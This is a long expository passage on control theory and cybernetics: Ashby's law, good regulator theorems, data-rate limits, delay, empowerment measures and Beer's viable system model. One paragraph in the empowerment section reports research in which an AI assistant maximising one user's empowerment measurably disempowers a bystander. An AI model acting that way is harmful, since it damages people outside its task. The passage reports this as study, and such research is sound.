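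Wentworth changes the goal from minimum entropy to maximum expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities. The simplest optimal regulator then bases its response on the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has seen. If two thermometer readings imply the same odds of a draught and the same odds of a cold flask, the regulator should treat them alike. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a similar result for minimum entropy and also allows chance to affect the outcome. In both versions, the regulator only has to behave as if it had calculated the probabilities.

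Wentworth's second result does require something inside the regulator. It has four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Some information arrives early, and the regulator must store what it needs from it until later information arrives.
3. Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
4. The later information can set many different problems. For any two different sets of probabilities over the system's state, at least one of these problems has different best answers.

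A day nurse might write a note for the night nurse without knowing what will come up overnight. If any problem could come up, the note must record everything the day nurse learned that bears on the patient's condition, and if it must also be as short as possible, it can contain nothing else. Wentworth proves that under these conditions the stored information must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities over the system's states, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

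The result depends mostly on the fourth condition. A thermostat that only turns a heater on or off can discard nearly all the information it receives, and no real regulator makes perfect decisions. The result is probably best read as a reason why a regulator with limited memory and unpredictable tasks would benefit from a model.

### Three repairs from 2025

The internal model principle, a control engineering result from the 1970s, is related to the theorem but stricter. By this principle, a controller that cancels a class of disturbances exactly must, under certain conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady heat loss, for example, a heater's controller must add up past errors so that the heater keeps supplying the extra heat after the error has gone.

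Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind one version of it:

1. An environment produces disturbances and nothing influences it in return. The controller sees the full state of the plant, which is the thing it controls.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
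3. Once it is there, the controller runs on its own, without responding to the plant.
4. In this settled condition, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Baltieri and colleagues prove from the first three assumptions that the controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. With the fourth, they get the traditional result that the controller models the environment. A model here is a simplified copy that moves in step with the original. A greenhouse controller with a 24-hour counter models the sun in this sense, because each position of the counter corresponds to a set of positions of the sun, and both move on together.

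They find the fourth assumption hard to justify. The third also fails in many ordinary cases, because a controller must keep reacting to a noisy system to hold it within a margin of error. If clouds pass over the greenhouse, for example, a counter won't be enough. The paper also shows that a model of this kind is a special case of Bayesian filtering, which means updating beliefs about a hidden state as evidence arrives. The case is rather empty because the beliefs change with time but never in response to the evidence.

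Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop most of these assumptions. Their agent may see only part of its environment, and it may regulate itself, as an animal regulates its body temperature. They do assume that time moves in steps and that nothing happens by chance. An agent counts as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside.

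They prove that this holds exactly when an observer can interpret each state of the agent as a belief, meaning a set of states that the environment might be in. These beliefs must always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, and must always imply that the goal is satisfied. With a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C, the observer might treat "heater on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 23 °C.

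A model in this sense is an interpretation that an observer can choose to apply, and it can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. The theorem therefore holds for every good regulator partly because it requires so little, and Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must start by building a model.

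*The Algorithmic Regulator* uses a third meaning. It treats the world and the regulator as two deterministic computer programs that interact. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes the shortest description of the world shorter. The number of bits saved is M. Δ is the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the shortest description of the output. The paper assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance, and proves that, given the output,

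probability of a particular world and regulator ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant that depends on the computer used to define the descriptions. If Δ is 100 bits and M is 80, the limit is C × 2^−20, or about C divided by a million. Good regulation is therefore evidence that the two programs share information, without requiring the regulator to copy the world's dynamics. An ordinary on/off thermostat passes this test, although its temperature keeps cycling and so it fails the internal model principle's standard of exact regulation.

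The result allows exceptions. Someone who silences a noisy machine by unplugging it gets a very simple output while knowing almost nothing about the machine. The quantities also cannot be computed exactly. Compression software gives only upper limits on the two description lengths, so an estimated Δ could be too high or too low.

### Too few moves or too little sight

None of these theorems shows that a regulator needs a detailed model of its system. The limit on information is the firmer addition to Ashby's law. It means that a regulator with enough possible responses can still fail because it has too little information to choose among them.

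Two hypothetical water baths each face 16 equally likely disturbances, with no buffering. The first has 16 heater settings, but its sensor shows only whether a disturbance is one of the eight that warm the water or one of the eight that cool it. The second has a sensor that identifies every disturbance, but only two heater settings. In each case the mutual information between disturbance and response is at most 1 bit, so at least 3 of the original 4 bits remain, and the water will take at least eight different temperatures.

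The owner couldn't use the temperature records to tell the two faults apart. A better sensor would help only the first bath, and extra heater settings would help only the second. An insulating jacket could help both if it made pairs of disturbances equivalent.

The owner could find a clue in which heater settings get used. The first bath has no reason to use more than two of its 16 settings, because it can't detect when the others would help. A government agency that uses only two of its fifty sanctions may have the same problem.

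## How fast a regulator must act

The calculations so far have measured variety in bits per disturbance. If disturbances arrive twice as often, a regulator needs the same number of bits for each one in half the time, so variety has to be measured as a rate, in bits per second or per day.

In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's telegraph can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits a second. This is normally enough to keep a ship safe, so disturbances such as gusts, traffic and shoals normally amount to no more than that.

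In another exercise, a general faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of 10^6 bits a day. Ten signallers bring him intelligence, each sending 60 letters a minute for 8 hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day.

| Flow | Bits a day |
|---|---|
| Enemy manoeuvres | 10,000,000 |
| Intelligence from the signallers | 576,000 |
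| Dictated orders | 360,000 |

The signallers bring in less than 6% of the information that complete regulation would take, so they would need 17 days to report one day's manoeuvres. More signallers wouldn't solve the problem, because the general's orders carry even less. In exact terms, a regulator falls behind when disturbances that need a response arrive at a higher rate, in bits, than its channels can carry.

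The million bits per division is only a figure from an exercise, though, and most of what an enemy division does probably needs no response.

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the same limit to AI agents built on language models, and advise engineers to check the channel before trying to improve the agent's decisions. Their inequality leaves out buffering, so it overstates the damage in any buffered system.

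### Errors that grow on their own

In the general's sum, each missed manoeuvre is a fixed loss, but some errors grow if nobody corrects them, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a palm. Control engineers call such a system unstable, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate of information needed to keep it under control. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Tatikonda and Mitter proved one of the general versions, and Nair and Evans were among those who extended the theorem to noisy systems.

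The theorem covers linear systems, in which doubling an error doubles all its later effects. A regulator can stabilise such a system through a channel only if

R > Σ log₂ |λ|

where R is the channel's rate in bits per step. Each λ is a growth factor, the number by which an error in one independent direction multiplies at each step. The sum includes only the growth factors greater than one in size.

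Suppose that an error doubles at each step, and the regulator knows only that it lies somewhere in an interval 1 cm wide. One step later, the interval is 2 cm wide. The regulator can push the system left or right, but a push of known size moves the interval without narrowing it. To narrow it, the regulator needs information. A 1-bit message can tell it which half of the interval contains the error, which brings the width back to 1 cm. Any new disturbance then widens the interval a little, so the regulator needs slightly more than 1 bit per step. With only 0.9 bits per step, the interval would grow by about 7% each step and be 1,024 times as wide after 100 steps.

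When two errors grow at once, the uncertainty is an area. If they grow by factors of 2 and 1.5, the area triples at each step, so the regulator needs more than log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per step. Adding an error that shrinks by itself doesn't lower this figure, because being more certain about one error doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the others.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of different messages a regulator needs if it receives one per step. This number is the factor by which the error grows each step, rounded down, plus one. An error that doubles each step requires three messages, while one that grows by a factor of at least 1 but less than 2 requires only two, such as "left" and "right".

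The two-message method is simple when disturbances have a known maximum size, B. If the error is at most C and the growth factor is a, the regulator pushes against the error with a force of aC/2. With a = 1.5, B = 1 and C = 4, an error between 0 and 4 grows to between 0 and 6. A push of 3 brings it to between −3 and 3, and a new disturbance widens that to between −4 and 4, so the error stays in its original range. In general, the method limits the error to B/(1 − a/2), and no other two-message method can guarantee a lower limit.

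| Growth factor | Largest error, in units of B |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 20 |
| 1.99 | 200 |

So the data-rate theorem's minimum only stops an error from growing forever. It doesn't keep the error within limits that anyone would accept.

The method also fails if a disturbance can occasionally exceed B, because the regulator then keeps pushing as though the error were still in range, and the error grows without limit. Kostina and colleagues solve this by using some of the messages to check whether the error is still in the assumed range. If it isn't, the regulator stops pushing and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the error. This still takes only 1 bit per step.

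### The same information in fewer, larger doses

If an error doubles at each step and a regulator acts only once every ten steps, the error grows 1,024-fold between corrections. The regulator then needs more than 10 bits per action. The minimum rate is the same as before, more than 1 bit per step, but the error grows much larger before each correction.

Suppose each step brings a new disturbance of at most 1 unit. One regulator gets 2 bits and acts at every step. By the same reasoning as above, its error never exceeds 2 units. A second regulator gets 20 bits and acts only at every tenth step. Its average rate is also 2 bits per step, but its error can reach 1,024 units, because a disturbance that arrives just after one action doubles at every step until the next. Unlimited information at every tenth step would reduce this only to 1,023. An average rate in bits per year is therefore a poor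 guide to how well an agency that meets once a quarter can limit errors.

### Delay

A regulator can also receive information on time but act on it too late. In Ashby's game the regulator always responds in time, like a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat strikes. Where that isn't possible, he suggests sending the information faster. For example, a merchant can cable ahead so that the port is ready for a ship with a perishable cargo.

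Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, modelled a cyclist on a bumpy, winding trail, whose errors add up but don't multiply. They proved that the worst error, as a multiple of the largest disturbance, is at least

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

where R is the rate in bits per step and T is the delay in steps, minus any advance warning. With a delay of three steps and 1 bit per step, the worst error is at least 4. Raising the rate to 5 bits brings that down to about 3.03, and no rate can bring it below 3. Cutting the delay to one step, still with 1 bit, brings it down to 2. Enough advance warning makes the delay term disappear, which is why a cyclist can handle a sharp bend more easily than a hidden rock.

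In their experiment, four people steered along a trail on a screen while the software delayed their steering, made it coarser, or did both. The error with both was roughly the sum of the errors that each caused alone. The paper also examines how best to use a fixed amount of nerve tissue. A few thick fibres carry signals quickly but transmit less information per second, while many thin ones are slower but transmit more. In the model, the best design uses fast, crude fibres for the reflexes that deal with bumps and slow, accurate ones for planning the route. This works because the bumps and the bends in the trail are independent, and only the bends are visible in advance. An organisation that tried to copy the design would need some way to distinguish the disturbances it can foresee from those it can't.

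A late correction can also be worse than none. Suppose something warms a water bath by 1 °C, and after that only the thermostat changes the bath's temperature. Every minute, the thermostat makes a correction equal to the full error it reads. This table shows the error in °C when the readings are up to date, one minute old or two minutes old.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
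|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One minute old | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Two minutes old | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each correction is exactly right for the error the thermostat read. If the readings are one minute old, the bath swings between too hot and too cold forever. If they are two minutes old, the swings grow, and by minute 14 the bath is 7 °C too cold. If the thermostat had done nothing, the error would have stayed at 1 °C.

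One remedy is to make smaller corrections. If the thermostat with two-minute-old readings corrects only a quarter of the error each time, the bath is within 0.15 °C of its target from the sixth minute on. The thermostat can reach the target faster if it keeps track of the corrections it has made that its readings don't yet show. It then makes one correction and waits, and the bath is back on target at minute 3. This requires a simple model of the thermostat's effect on the bath, and it works only if the delay is known. Economists who favour fixed rules for monetary policy argue that central banks are in a worse position because the lags in their policies are long and variable, so a cut in interest rates meant for a recession may take effect in the following boom.

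### Actions that may not work

The data-rate theorem assumes that the regulator's actions have their intended effect. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) considers a regulator that sees the error clearly but acts through an unreliable actuator, the part that carries out its actions. Control capacity is the most uncertainty, in bits per step, that the regulator can remove through this actuator. The regulator can stabilise the system if the control capacity is greater than log₂ of the growth factor, and can't if it is smaller.

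The formula is

C = max over d of −(1/η) log₂ E[|1 + Bd|^η]

Here B is the random strength of the action, d is the size of the action relative to the error, and E is the average over the possible values of B. The number η sets how heavily large errors count. The regulator has to keep the average error bounded when η = 1 and the average squared error bounded when η = 2.

If an order takes full effect half the time and otherwise does nothing, the best policy is always to order a correction of the whole error (d = −1). The error then either vanishes or stays unchanged, with equal probability, so the average in the formula is ½. The control capacity is therefore 1/η bits, which is 1 bit for the average error (η = 1) and half a bit for the average squared error (η = 2).

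Controlling an error that doubles at each step takes more than 1 bit of control capacity, so this regulator can't keep the average squared error within bounds, even with perfect observation. The error is usually small, because any successful order removes it. But a run of k failures has probability 1/2^k and multiplies the squared error by 4^k, so longer runs add more and more to the average. If the error must never exceed a fixed limit, the regulator's control capacity is zero, because a run of failures can be any length. Under the weakest standard that Ranade and Sahai use, the average logarithm of the error, the capacity is infinite. Whether this regulator is fast enough therefore depends on how much rare, large errors matter.

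Better communication doesn't make an unreliable actuator more predictable, because an engineer can encode a message to protect it from noise but can't encode a physical push. Knowing in advance how the actuator will behave can help a lot. Suppose that each order has either its intended effect or exactly the opposite one, with equal odds. The regulator then can't get the average squared error any lower than it would be if it did nothing. With 1 bit of information per order, telling it beforehand which effect to expect, it could remove the whole error every time.

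*When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) instead puts the randomness in the regulator's readings and gives a first proof of a limit for that case.

### When the minimum rate applies

The theorem sets no minimum rate for a system whose errors shrink on their own. If an error halves at each step and each new disturbance is at most 1 unit, the error never exceeds 2 units, even without a regulator. But if the error shrinks by only 10% a step, it can reach 10 units, so a system that fails at 5 units needs a regulator even though it is stable. The theorem therefore doesn't help with many ordinary regulation problems, in which the system is stable but its steady state is poor.

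Ordinary channel capacity may not be the right measure for a noisy channel. Shannon's codes usually make errors rare by adding delay, and an unstable system keeps moving while the regulator waits. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* uses a stricter measure, anytime capacity, which counts only bits that become rapidly more reliable the longer the receiver waits. *Linear Coding of LTI Sources Over Vector Gaussian Channels* (2026) describes an exception, in which ordinary capacity is enough to keep the error of an estimate within bounds for certain channels with noiseless feedback.

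The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows how the system behaves. Okano and Ishii (2012), in *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels*, show that when the growth factors are only roughly known, the conditions on the data rate depend on the size of that uncertainty. A limited data rate can still be enough without full knowledge of the system. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy for a system that grows unpredictably, and *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) gives one for disturbances of unknown size. Like Ashby, all these papers take the goal as given, usually to keep an error near zero.

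Where the theorem applies, its minimum can be low. Controlling a problem that doubles every ten days takes only a little more than 0.1 bits a day. In principle, the general's 360,000 bits of orders would be enough for almost 360,000 independent errors that each double daily. A regulator is therefore likely to run out of bits only if a great many separate problems are growing at once or if problems are growing very fast. With a single growing problem, delay is more likely to be the difficulty. If the problem doubles every ten days and the response takes thirty, the problem will be eight times as large when the response arrives.

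## Empowerment and its relation to requisite variety

The channels discussed so far carry information about disturbances to a regulator, or orders from it. A channel can also run from an agent's actions to its later observations, and the capacity of this channel measures how much the agent can influence what it observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv named this capacity empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005).

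Empowerment was meant to be a motive general enough to guide an animal or a robot that has no particular goal. Money, high status in a group of chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player) all let their owner do more things later. Counting actions doesn't capture this, because an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control, while one that can reliably bring about either of two results has a choice.

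### The definition

Empowerment is

max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the reading of the agent's sensor after the last action, and p(a) is a set of probabilities for the possible sequences. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the actions and the reading. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that each sequence could carry if someone used the agent's actions to send messages to its sensor with the best possible code. It measures what the agent could do, which may be far more than it ever does.

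Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv count only effects that the agent itself can perceive, so an agent's empowerment depends on its sensors. Their second paper from the same year, *Empowerment*, compares turning a page with the left hand and with the right. The results are the same to someone who sees only the page, but different to someone who also feels the hand move. A neurosurgeon may know that you can make a certain neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect, the neuron adds nothing to your empowerment.

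Empowerment also depends on the horizon, n, because it doesn't count effects that appear only after n steps. It depends on the agent's starting state too. An agent in the corner of a room can reach fewer places than one in the middle, so researchers usually calculate a separate value for each state.

An agent may know only its rough context, such as being in the north half of a building, and not its exact state. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) define contextual empowerment as the agent's average empowerment across contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. Knowing the context can raise an agent's empowerment and never lowers it.

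### How to calculate it

*Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that when nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach. For example, suppose an agent on an endless square grid can step in any of four directions or stay where it is, and its sensor shows its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells (2.32 bits) for one step and 61 cells (5.93 bits) for five. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but most of them end in the same cell as another sequence.

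When the outcomes of actions are partly random, researchers normally use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the action probabilities to find those that maximize empowerment. Suppose an agent has three buttons. One always makes a room hot, one always makes it cold, and the third is equally likely to do either.

1. The algorithm starts by giving each button a probability of 1/3.
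2. It scores each button by how far its results differ from the average result. The hot and cold buttons score 1 bit each and the third scores 0. The average score, 0.67 bits, is the first estimate of empowerment.
3. It multiplies each probability by 2 to the power of the button's score and rescales the three so that they add up to one. They are now 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

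The estimates are 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94 bits, and they tend to 1 bit as the third button's probability approaches zero. An unreliable button adds nothing if reliable ones can already produce the same results.

### A box on a grid and a pole on a cart

Klyubin and colleagues tested the measure by putting a box on the grid and calculating the agent's five-step empowerment from every cell. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor showed the box's position.

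| | Sensor shows agent and box | Sensor shows agent only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so an agent near it can reach as few as 58 cells. An agent next to a pushable box can bring about roughly 220 different combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent's sensor doesn't show the box, pushing it doesn't change any reading, and the agent is no better off than on an empty grid.

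In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues simulated a standard control engineering problem, balancing a pole hinged to a cart. The controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. At each step it chose the push that led to the state with the highest empowerment, calculated over all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, with the pole's angle as the only observation. It balanced the pole without being given that goal. An upright pole has higher empowerment because the pushes can still send it either way, and empowerment falls to zero once the pole leans too far for any sequence of pushes to change where it ends up.

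The controller became a regulator just by keeping its options open, but this worked because the state that people wanted also happened to offer many options. Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment-maximising agent won't seek out a goal state that offers few options. In a maze, for example, an agent in a dead end can only stay or leave, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment over one step. It would avoid dead ends even if its food were in one.

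### Regulation clears the channel

Ashby connected regulation to this kind of channel half a century before the term "empowerment" was introduced. In his scheme, a controller C that directs a perfect regulator R can produce any outcome or sequence of outcomes it selects, so C has a noiseless channel to the outcome. Disturbances are the noise on that channel, and regulation removes them. Ashby concludes that achieving control may necessarily depend on achieving regulation.

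In one of his exercises, C is to send 20 bits a second to the outcome while D supplies 5 bits a second of noise. The environment absorbs some of the noise, so only 2 bits a second of it would reach the outcome if R did nothing. For complete control, R must then receive at least 20 bits a second from C and at least 2 from D.

In the three-by-three game, the capacity of C's channel depends on what R can see. Each row and column of the game's table contains a, b and c once. Suppose D's three moves are equally likely.

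If R sees D's move, it can force any of the three letters. Its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

If R sees nothing, all three letters are equally likely whatever R plays. The outcome gives no information about R's move, so empowerment is zero.

Suppose R learns only whether D played 1. A third of the time D played 1, and R has its full 1.58 bits. Otherwise D played 2 or 3, with equal odds. Then α gives a or c, β gives b or c, and γ gives a or b. Each outcome rules out one of R's moves and leaves two, so it carries 1.58 − 1 = 0.58 bits about R's move. The average is ⅓ × 1.58 + ⅔ × 0.58 = 0.92 bits.

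| What R learns about D | R's information about D | Empowerment | Uncertainty R must leave in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact move | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Whether the move is 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

The last column is the least average uncertainty, in bits, for someone who knows what R knows. It and empowerment always add up to 1.58, apart from rounding. In this game, for every bit that R learns about D, R can remove one bit from the outcome if its job is to hold one letter, and C can put one bit into the outcome if C wants to vary it. Girolami and colleagues similarly describe the mutual information between regulator and disturbance as the information that the regulator can use to reach its goal.

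The two figures match because both equal log₂ 3 minus the uncertainty that R still has about D. If R chooses its moves with equal probability, the three letters are equally likely, so the outcome has an entropy of log₂ 3. To someone who knows R's move, the outcome is exactly as uncertain as D's move, so subtracting that uncertainty gives empowerment. D's entropy is also log₂ 3 here, so the same subtraction gives R's information about D.

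The match disappears if D's moves aren't equally likely. If D always plays 1, R's information about D is zero, but R can still force any letter, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. The 0.92 figure also assumes, as the definition of contextual empowerment does, that whoever reads the outcome knows the context. An observer who saw only the letters would learn less.

### Many options and no hold

Perfect regulation gives C a clear channel, but one can exist without any regulation. In the smaller table from the discussion of the law, with outcomes a, b and c in one row and d, e and f in the other, the outcome always reveals R's move, so R has 1.58 bits of empowerment even without observing D. Yet R can't block any of the disturbance.

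Unlike requisite variety, empowerment involves no list of acceptable outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person's empowerment is higher when they can reach none of their goals. The person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot decides what will respond to the person's actions. The robot can block all four goals and give the person a board of seven switches. The person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. The robot can instead freeze the switches and let the person reach any goal. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

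A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches, which are useless for all four goals. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. A sensible designer would exclude the switches from the measure, but that requires deciding what matters, and the main attraction of the measure was that nobody had to.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on which action leads to which result. Suppose R delivers b whenever C asks for a, c for b, and a for c. C never gets the letter it asks for, but its channel still carries 1.58 bits. C could spot the pattern and compensate, but the figure would not change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a similar case for a related measure, how much can be learned about a person's goal from the results. In their example, two interfaces both score 0.9 bits, although one gives people what they want 90% of the time and the other never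 does.

A thermostat, by contrast, can have little empowerment and still keep the temperature acceptable. The water bath from the discussion of buffering, with 16 disturbances and the thicker jacket, needs only 1 bit of responses if two temperatures are acceptable, so a heater that is either on or off could be enough. The thermostat's empowerment over one step can't exceed 1 bit, far less than that of the person with the switches.

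Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent that can reliably reach any one of N mutually exclusive goals must have at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. Like Ashby's law, the theorem gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, so an agent with that much empowerment may still be unable to reach some of the goals. Even in their 50,000 simulated states with no useless switches or scrambled results, ranking the states by empowerment agreed only moderately with ranking them by a score based on how reachable the goals were. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

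### What a regulator could do and what it does

Empowerment is defined as a maximum over every possible way of choosing actions, including ones the agent would never use. It is therefore closer to what *Reframing AI Loss of Control* calls intrinsic variety than to what it calls effective variety.

One response is to measure actual behaviour instead, as *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does for AI agents built on language models. Its "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the actions an agent takes and the states that follow, averaged over the states it visits. This comes with a guarantee about the agent's average reward, but only if rewards follow a uniform distribution across states, which is true of few real tasks.

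Effective empowerment would also be a poor test of a regulator. When R holds the outcome at a in the three-by-three game, the outcome never varies, so it shares no information with R's moves. Any regulator with one fixed response to each situation would have zero effective empowerment, because its actions never vary within a situation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point about people who pursue a known goal without randomness. A low score could therefore come from helplessness or from complete success.

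Another response is to keep the maximum but restrict the actions. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines "feasible empowerment", which counts only the action sequences that the agent's starting budget allows. For an agency, the equivalent would count only sanctions that it has the money, staff and legal authority to impose. This seems the better fix for institutions because it excludes nominal powers that the agency can't use, although it wouldn't detect an agency that could act but chose not to.

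### Who the agent is

It isn't obvious whose actions to count when measuring a ministry's empowerment, because thousands of people in it act and observe separately, whereas an animal or a robot has one set of actuators and one set of sensors.

Suppose three officials decide cases by majority vote. If they always agree on a vote beforehand, the panel can choose yes or no, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If each votes alone and the other two votes are as unpredictable as coin tosses, one official's vote changes the result only when the others split, which happens half the time. That official's empowerment is 0.19 bits. The three officials' figures add up to only 0.57 bits, so the panel's empowerment can't be calculated by adding up its members'.

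*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to several agents by treating everyone else's actions as noise on each agent's channel. The paper reports simulations of two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum, and acted to maximise its empowerment over that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, its pendulum usually swung upright and stayed there, holding the other down through the tendon. When the agents were similarly strong, both pendulums could get upright, though each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant one. If one agent instead maximised the other's empowerment, the other could get its pendulum upright with less strength than it would have needed alone.

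They also simulated a flock of 125 agents. Under the standard rule, where each agent turns towards its neighbours' direction, the whole flock soon moved the same way and average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent maximised its own empowerment over its heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. This result is awkward if we think of the flock as an institution, because a group whose members all act together probably gets more done, yet its members have lower empowerment.

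An increase in one party's empowerment can also reduce that of others, whether they are members of the institution or outsiders. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses an AI assistant that acts to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander shares the same environment. The bystander loses empowerment if the assistant often enough chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense. In tests that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite, an assistant of this kind measurably reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the computer-generated environments. A rise in a regulator's empowerment may likewise reduce that of the courts or the people it regulates. This is sometimes the purpose of regulation, but it means that "more empowerment" isn't a goal that everyone in an institution could share.

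### Which outcomes, how finely and how far ahead

Empowerment doesn't require a goal, but somebody still has to choose the list of outcomes, S. For an institution, S would be whatever the institution measures. Under the 2005 definition, an environmental agency that never tests rivers would have no empowerment over them, even though its permits decide what flows into them. The agency could raise its empowerment by testing the rivers, which would be a real improvement. It could also raise its empowerment by recording the colour of the ink on its permits, which would do nothing to improve its control over the rivers.

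A measure based on reachable goals avoids the ink problem, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that its value depends on the list of candidate goals. People who disagree about what a central bank or a police force is for would write different lists. The measure also assumes that everyone sees the full state of the environment, and that each goal is either met or not met within a fixed period. Most public aims, such as keeping prices stable, can be partly met and have no end date.

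Empowerment also depends on how finely the outcomes are listed. Suppose an analyst treats a central bank's interest rate as the outcome. If the bank can set any rate from 0 to 10% in steps of a quarter of a point, it has 41 options, or 5.4 bits. In steps of a hundredth of a point, it has 1,001 options, or almost 10 bits, but hardly any more control over inflation. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* makes the general point that information applies to specific scales. A financial regulator, for instance, might have many options for dealing with any single bank but very few for dealing with a panic that involves all of them.

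The choice of horizon can reverse a comparison between institutions. If interest rates take more than a year to affect prices, a central bank has almost no empowerment over inflation at six months but may have a good deal at two years. A court that can halt a policy within a week has the opposite pattern, with more empowerment at the short horizon than at the long one. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* handles this by fixing the starting state, the horizon and the way of classifying outcomes before calculating anything. That makes the choices explicit, but it doesn't show which are right for a ministry, and two analysts could publish very different figures without either making a mistake.

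Finally, calculating empowerment requires the probability of each result if the agent took each action, and past records may not supply it. Central banks tend to cut rates when a recession is coming, so the records show cuts followed by bad times. Salge and colleagues require an analyst to rule out common causes like this, and the cleanest way is to try every action from the same starting point. Klyubin and his colleagues could do that on a grid, but nobody can do it with an economy, so an empowerment figure for a central bank would have to come from an economic model and would be only as accurate as that model.

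Empowerment is easier to defend as a measure when the question is narrow, such as whether an agency can detectably change the level of one pollutant in one river within two years on its present budget. If the best estimate of the agency's empowerment over that pollutant is close to zero, the agency can't be regulating it, whatever other powers it has.

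## Beer's viable system model

Stafford Beer spent about thirty years working out how to organise an institution so that it has enough control over its own affairs. He had been the production controller of a steelworks, and his first book, in 1959, warned that simple control systems have too little variety for the environments they face. *Brain of the Firm* (1972) presented a design based on the human nervous system. Some readers dismissed it as an analogy, so in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he derived the design again from general principles. This design, the viable system model, describes the five functions that any organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. "Viable" means capable of independent existence, as it does in embryology.

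### Closing the gap

Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, lists regulators that he thought lacked requisite variety. In his view, monetary controls can't regulate the economy, Britain's Finance Act can't regulate tax evasion, and police procedures can't suppress crime. He asks why, if Ashby's law is a truism, managers constantly act as if it were false.

Beer's examples rely on the short form of the law of requisite variety, which omits buffering and the range of acceptable outcomes. Most people pay their taxes without any action by the tax office, and no government expects to catch every evader. The Finance Act may therefore need much less variety than the evaders have.

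An organisation's environment has far more variety than its operations, and its operations have far more than its managers. Suppose a hospital trust, a public body that runs several hospitals, has 40 wards. On any day, each ward is running normally, short of nurses, short of beds, or short of both. That makes 2 bits of variety per ward and 80 bits for the trust, or about 10^24 possible states. A chief executive who can choose among 16 decisions a day has 4 bits of variety.

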